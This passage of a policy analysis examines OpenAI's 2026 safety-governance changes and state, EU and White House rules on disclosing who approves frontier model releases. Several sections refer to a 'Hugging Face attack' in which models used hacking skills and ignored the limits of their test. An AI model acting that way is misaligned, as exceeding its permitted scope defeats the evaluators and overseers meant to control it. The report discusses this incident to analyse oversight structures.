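The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned its subjects to senior staff in other teams. According to the newspaper, OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" before its share sale. Altman had been telling employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. CTech reported in *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* that the sale could value the company at $1 trillion.

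OpenAI replied on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

| Point | Financial Times | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scandinaro is no longer Head of Preparedness | Yes | Not disputed |
| Different people lead on different dangers | Yes | Yes |
| The Preparedness team still exists | No | Yes |
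| Who coordinates the work | No single team | Jain |

In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget accepted the denial and apologised for the article's first version. It added that it "understands" Scandinaro's exit from the post to be the only change to the team. Engadget didn't identify a source for this claim, which probably came from OpenAI and so should not count as independent confirmation. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

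Both accounts could be accurate if they use "team" differently. The specialists may all still work at OpenAI, share meetings and report to the same person, which the company could fairly call a team. The newspaper's sources may have meant that the group had lost its own leader and its separate place in the organisation. A shared budget or a joint assessment of each model would show that the specialists still worked as a team, but OpenAI didn't mention either in its statement.

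"Disbanded" was probably too strong, since nobody appears to have lost a job. But OpenAI's denial does not contradict the more important part of the story. By the company's own description, Jain is responsible for all three dangers as well as the rest of safety systems, and no one below her is responsible for all three.

OpenAI divided its preparedness work by subject for most of 2025, then advertised for a new Head of Preparedness in December. Seven months later it was again dividing the work by subject. It may have concluded that the post was unnecessary once each area of risk had a strong leader, but it hasn't explained the change.

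The three subjects match the dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so each danger has a leader responsible for it. An event like the Hugging Face attack is harder to assign, because the models used hacking skills and also ignored the limits of their test. The cybersecurity leader would naturally study the hacking, but the models' disregard for their limits is closer to alignment, which belongs to a different part of Glaese's organisation. Somebody has to notice that the two problems are dangerous together, and a Head of Preparedness would have had the time and the duty to do so.

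### Chen's case for merging safety with research

Chen told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, so a safety team that saw each model only late in development would have little time to change anything.

If a model became unexpectedly good at biology halfway through training, a separate safety department might not learn of this until weeks later, when the model arrived for testing, and could then only ask for filters or a delay. A safety researcher working with the training team could see the early results, order extra tests at once and persuade colleagues to remove some of the training data. This would be less disruptive than a delay and probably safer, since a model that never learned something dangerous does not need a filter to hide it. The Hugging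 Face attack strengthens Chen's argument, because it happened during testing, before any review at launch could have helped.

TNW adds that plenty of organisations have made the same change to their security teams and called it an improvement.

Critics quoted by The Next Web say a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Similarly, aidatumpoint argues that the structure that remains at OpenAI matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left.

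The objection is easiest to see once a model is finished. Suppose the biology leader wants three more weeks of tests. The request goes to Jain, then to Glaese and then to Chen, whose organisation has promised the model. Any of them can talk the biology leader down to one week, and nobody outside research need hear that the original request was for three. Managers do this with all sorts of requests, usually for good reasons. A separate safety department would have at least one senior person with no model to deliver, and the disagreement would reach the chief executive largely unchanged.

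The SAG is supposed to prevent this, because it receives test results as well as management. But it may never learn about a test that a manager decided not to run. Altman can also delegate the final decision on a release, and OpenAI's rules do not stop him from choosing Chen, who would then be ruling on advice based largely on his own staff's work.

OpenAI slowed Astra in August, about a month after the merger. This is the best evidence that the merged structure can still delay a model, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision. It might have come from Jain's teams pressing for caution, Chen listening to them, or Altman acting on his own.

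Chen makes a good case for having safety staff work alongside researchers, but that doesn't justify letting a research executive decide their budgets, promotions and access to the chief executive. OpenAI could have kept the safety teams close to the models and had Jain report to Altman, or given her regular private meetings with the board's Safety and Security Committee. This would slow the company a little, because Chen could no longer settle every disagreement himself, but those are the disagreements someone else most needs to hear.

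### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson ran safety transparency, a function within Safety Systems that explained OpenAI's technical safety work to the public. His team wrote the system cards, the reports that accompany major models. According to 程's *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (2026), he was also the main drafter of the second Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI adopted in April 2025. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reported that he had worked on the safety reports for 12 launches.

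He had no known vote on releases, so he did not strictly hold a decision role. But few people had a better view of the process, because he saw the evidence on each model's dangers and protections and then had to describe them.

He gave his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. "OpenAI has thrived by trial and error", he wrote, and this method "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as saying that his colleagues were smart and hard-working but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

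OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These improvements are specific, and most address the Hugging Face attack, but they do not answer Robinson's complaint about pace. In the same week, OpenAI had held back a new version of Astra after it failed safety tests, which shows that the company will sometimes delay a launch. Robinson could reply that finding a fault in a finished model is the method he was criticising.

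The framework's main drafter blamed the company's culture more than its rules. He thought the people who had to exercise judgement under the framework had too little time. This criticism fits the framework, which leaves many decisions to management.

Some readers were less impressed. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports a suggestion on social media that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they held and sold. In Forlini's account of OpenAI's employee share buyouts, two former employees said that many people, not all of them senior, had made about $10 million, which helps explain the suspicion. Robinson's own holdings are not public. Disclosure would be useful, but wealth is a poor reason to dismiss his argument, because an employee who can afford to leave is freer to speak than one who needs the salary.

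Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals. OpenAI had not announced a successor by 3 October. The vacancy matters because the public learns about the company's safety decisions mostly from his team's reports.

### The three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

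None of the three is known to have held a safety decision role. They worked on safety and alignment, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Their own accounts differ from one another, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) has the fullest version of them.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups the company had allowed to examine internal records of the attack. He wrote that he was told only verbally, and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

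Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. Over a thousand employees of AI companies had endorsed the idea in July.

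OpenAI's replies became somewhat more detailed. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a post on X on 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators and preserving people's ability to monitor what models do.

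Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. OpenAI's explanation is more consistent than it may look, because its first statement mentioned "accessing" information, which fits what Wang says she was told. An ordinary breach of the rules is also easiest to imagine in her case. The other two cases are harder to judge. Talking to METR was Korbak's job, so OpenAI would need to show which of his messages went too far, and METR declined to comment. Achiam, the former chief futurist, took the sensible middle position that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that whether the dismissals were reasonable depended crucially on the kind of information involved. He argued that OpenAI had not disclosed enough about it.

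The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. Wang wrote that employees would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". A careful employee who heard only that Korbak lost his job over METR would probably share less with METR. OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing secrets by publishing a clear rule on what staff may share with evaluators and giving dismissed employees its reasons in writing.

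The three addressed their letter of 8 October to the SSC, the SAG and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The SSC was the most useful of the three bodies to write to, because its directors do not work for the managers who dismissed the researchers and can demand the company's records on safety. The directors also have their own reason to investigate, since they rely on meetings with OpenAI's safety staff to learn what executives leave out. The SSC is not known to have replied.

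## What developers must and do disclose about who decides

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large AI developers to describe how they govern safety, but none of these laws makes a company tell the public who approves its models. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will collect the names of three contacts at each company but leave them off their public lists. The main contact's job is to answer officials' questions, so the contacts may have no part in decisions about models.

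Most companies volunteer little more. Readers can identify the executives with the final say at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI. Six developers have also promised the White House that they will each form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Press accounts of the commitments don't mention any duty to publish anyone's name.

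### Roles, powers, names and interests

A company can disclose that a role exists, what its holder is authorized to do, who the holder is, and what else that person does or owns. Some companies disclose only part of this. Google DeepMind, for instance, names the leaders of two safety councils but not the people who approve releases.

| Company | Role | Powers | Holder's name | Other posts and interests |
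|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and chief executive | Approve model decisions together | Jared Kaplan, in a 2024 announcement but not in the policy | His scientific post is public, and the co-founders' shareholdings became public before the share sale |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group (SAG), chief executive or delegate, board safety committee | The SAG advises, the chief executive decides, and the committee can halt a release | Chief executive and directors, but not the SAG's members | Directors' main jobs |
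| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate governance function"; a Launch Review forum in a separate report | Accepts the remaining risk; approves releases | None for either body | None for either body |
| Microsoft | Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or delegates | Make the final decision | None | None |
| Amazon | "Senior leadership" | Makes the "go/no-go decision" | None, though job titles point to likely holders | Only what the likely holders' job titles show |
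| Meta | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk | The Chief AI Officer approves releases, and both rate the risks | Alexandr Wang, from his public title; the director is not named | Wang also runs model development |
| xAI | Risk owners | Watch for incidents; nobody has a stated power to approve releases | None | None |

Meta's entry shows that a developer can disclose who decides even when that person is not independent, since Wang's conflict of interest is easy to see. Microsoft's approvers may well be more independent than Wang, but outsiders cannot check.

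Companies disclose least about the financial interests of the people who make safety decisions. The size of Kaplan's stake came out because Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public, and its safety policy would not have revealed it. The other six companies' published safety frameworks do not reveal what an approver stands to gain from a launch.

Some names emerge only indirectly, as Sandhini Agarwal's did at OpenAI and Summer Yue's did at Meta.

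### What the reports on each model record

A system card would be a natural place to record who accepted the remaining risk. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro named a council, and Meta's first report on Muse Spark named the two offices that decided its risk ratings. Neither document identified the person who signed off. Both companies' later reports are less specific, and OpenAI's card for Astra does not record who approved the release.

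*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of California's SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that covers these points satisfies the law even if it omits who read the assessments and decided to release the model.

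One more line would be enough to state which office approved the release, when it did so, and whether the company's advisers had recommended it. A company might object to disclosing the advisers' recommendation, since staff could become reluctant to dissent if every disagreement became public. It could still name the office and give the date.

### California's duty to describe governance

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they approach ten subjects. One is the review of risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. Another is "internal governance practices" to make sure staff carry out the framework.

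The section does not specify how much detail is enough. It may have prompted Google DeepMind to add a governance section to its framework in April 2026, but that governance section and xAI's are each no longer than a short paragraph.

A developer must also follow the framework it publishes. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This makes specific commitments in a framework legally enforceable. For example, Anthropic could face a penalty if it released a model without the RSO approval its policy requires.

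The same rule gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer whose framework requires approval from "the appropriate governance function" can hardly break that promise, because almost any approval would satisfy it. A $1 million fine is trivial for these companies, but their lawyers will still want to avoid a public lawsuit over who approved a decision. There is no evidence that Google or xAI chose their wording for this reason. Still, a law that penalises broken promises works better if it also sets a minimum for what companies must promise, and California's minimum for governance is very low.

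SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would take a legal risk if it claimed to have an independent safety officer while the post was vacant, but it could avoid that risk by never mentioning the officer.

### The clause New York dropped

New York came closer to requiring a responsible person. The original version of its RAISE Act would have made developers "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", as the National Law Review summarised it. According to JD Supra, developers would have had to include this designation in a published safety protocol. A company might have been able to give only a job title, but it would still have had to choose someone.

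The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no designation clause. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's list of subjects, but goes further by requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each one, including internal governance.

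New York's main addition is a disclosure statement, which a large developer must file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must name a main contact and two substitutes and give their contact details. The developer must renew it every two years or whenever the information materially changes. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details.

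The main contact is "responsible for receiving inquiries" from officials. A company could appoint three lawyers who have never attended a release meeting. The state would know whom to call in an emergency, but not who had approved the model that caused it.

The statement also covers ownership, but its thresholds are too high to reveal most conflicts of interest. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, while a publicly traded company must list only those who own at least 50 percent. One press estimate of the Anthropic founders' holdings implies that Kaplan owns about 1.4 percent, a stake worth billions of dollars but well below both thresholds.

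### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois has gone furthest. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, was the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to outside verification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to file the same three contacts as New York's law, starting on 1 January 2027, but they must renew the filing every year. The duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out.

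"Empowerment" is the most useful word in these laws for judging whether a safety officer has real influence. A thorough auditor would ask whether the officer can refuse to approve a model, has enough staff, and can reach the board without going through the executive who wants to launch it. At Meta, for example, the auditor would have to consider that the director reports to Wang.

The Illinois Act does not expressly require a company to designate anyone, although an auditor who found nobody in charge would presumably report it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act leaves "internal controls" undefined. A company can be penalized for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, but not for receiving a poor assessment of its safety officer.

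Publicity may therefore matter more than fines. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

Illinois sets stricter rules for the auditors than for the people they assess. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must also list everyone who worked on it. The law does not require a signature from the executive who approved the model, and that executive may own many of the company's shares.

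Illinois's whistleblower rules also protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would normally include an RSO or a Head of Preparedness. A company may not punish such an employee for telling the state, or a manager with the power to investigate, about a serious danger. This helps an officer who has been overruled inside the company, but it does not give that officer any decision-making power.

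### The European code of practice

Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. They can also show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company's framework to describe "how systemic risk responsibility is allocated" for assessing and reducing risks. "Systemic risk" here means the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. This requirement is more specific than California's clause because a company must explain how it divides responsibility, not just that it has governance practices. The chapter's list of what the framework must contain does not include anyone's name.

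The code also requires a framework to describe whether input from governments and other outsiders affects decisions to develop or release a model, and by what process. That description would have been useful in August 2026, when OpenAI privately told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. It should show readers whether such a conversation was a courtesy or part of the decision.

| Rule | Must describe governance | Must designate a senior person | Who learns names | Changes |
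|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | Nobody | Material changes to the framework published within 30 days, with reasons |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, in detail | No; an earlier version did | The regulator, for three contacts | As in California; contacts updated after a material change |
| Illinois, SB 315 (contacts from 2027, framework and audits from 2028) | Yes | Not expressly, but auditors assess it | The regulator, for three contacts | As in New York, with yearly renewal |
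| EU code of practice | Yes, including how responsibility is divided | Must allocate responsibility | No names among the framework's listed contents | Each update needs a dated changelog with reasons |

### If the officer resigns

Suppose the officer who approves models at a large developer resigns in March 2028, when all these rules apply, and the company leaves the post empty.

In California, the company's obligations depend on the wording of its own framework. If the framework requires that officer's approval for every release, the company must either appoint someone or change the framework and publish its reasons before it can lawfully release another model. If the framework refers only to "senior leadership", the company doesn't have to do or announce anything.

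New York and Illinois would learn of the vacancy if the officer was one of the three contacts, but the public would not. The Illinois auditor should notice it at the next yearly audit, though the company might have filled the post by then. OpenAI had no Head of Preparedness for about ten months in 2025 and 2026, a gap that could have fallen between two yearly audits.

Under the EU code, the company must keep its description of who is responsible up to date and explain each revision. A vacancy might require an update if someone else took over the work, but replacing one officer with another in the same post probably would not.

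The laws are therefore better at exposing changes to written procedures, such as Google's removal of its councils from its framework, than changes in personnel. OpenAI, for example, could move its Head of Preparedness to other work without changing its 2025 framework.

### The White House deadlines

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor should then assess them, and an independent committee of directors should receive reports from the staff, the internal team and the auditor.

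The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for their controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

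Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed. Trump called the accord morally binding, Mascellino reports, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

It could still change who oversees safety at some companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees that deal with safety. Google's AGI Futures Council includes senior managers, so it would not qualify as an independent committee. xAI's framework describes no role for directors in approving Grok. A committee of directors at SpaceX, its parent company, would add oversight if it reviewed individual models.

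The internal team is the weakest layer because, in Mascellino's account, it does not have to be independent, while the auditor and the board committee do. A company could put the team under the executive in charge of building the models, which is roughly what Meta and OpenAI have already done with their safety staff. The team's place in the organisation matters because its job includes making sure that somebody fixes the problems it finds. The companies could show whether the accord had changed anything by publishing the team's reporting line and its leader's other duties when they announce their timetables.

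### Whether to publish names

The best argument for publishing names is that outsiders can notice when a post becomes vacant. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's exit from OpenAI's Preparedness team became public because he mentioned it on LinkedIn. If OpenAI had kept a web page with the holder's name and start date, outsiders could have noticed the vacancy within days, and reporters could have asked who was doing the work.

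Naming the officeholder also lets people check for conflicts of interest. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's first RSO, was also its chief technology officer. Outsiders who did not know he was the RSO could not question whether the two jobs conflicted, and a description of the RSO's powers would not have told them that he held both.

Naming the officer publicly can also protect them. A company can quietly reassign an unknown employee who keeps objecting to launches, but it will have to answer questions if it moves someone named on its website. An officer whose name will appear beside an approval also has a strong reason to read the evidence first.

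There are good reasons to be cautious about publishing names. Staff who judge protections against biological weapons could face harassment. Spies and criminals would learn whose email might contain unredacted test results. Customers and investors could lobby a named officer during a delay. A company might also appoint a fairly junior person mainly to take the blame, so publishing a name without stating that person's powers could mislead readers about who was responsible.

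These dangers are serious for specialists but much less so for senior executives. Wang, Kaplan and Sam Altman are already famous, and confirming that they approve models would hardly add to the risks they face. The same applies to directors, whose names companies already publish. Most of the pressure on decision-makers comes from colleagues who know who is holding up their launch. Secrecy doesn't reduce that pressure, and it keeps outsiders from offering support.

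A company could publish most of what matters about staff below that level without naming them. OpenAI could state how many people sit on the SAG, how many of them run teams that build safeguards, and when the current chair's term began. xAI could publish similar facts about its risk owners. Readers could then spot a conflict of interest or a vacancy, but they could not tell whether a particular person had a history with the chief executive, as Yue had with Wang.

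A workable compromise could follow California's existing rule on redactions. A state could require developers to name their approvers in the framework, but let them remove a name, with an explanation, where publishing it would endanger security or public safety. Most companies could easily justify removing a virologist's name but would struggle to do so for a chief executive or a head of AI.

A regulator could hold the complete list either way, but it would need to know who approves models, since when, what other jobs those people do and what shares they own. New York and Illinois plan to collect different information. New York may not need another law to collect these facts, because its new office can adopt rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that improve safety and transparency.
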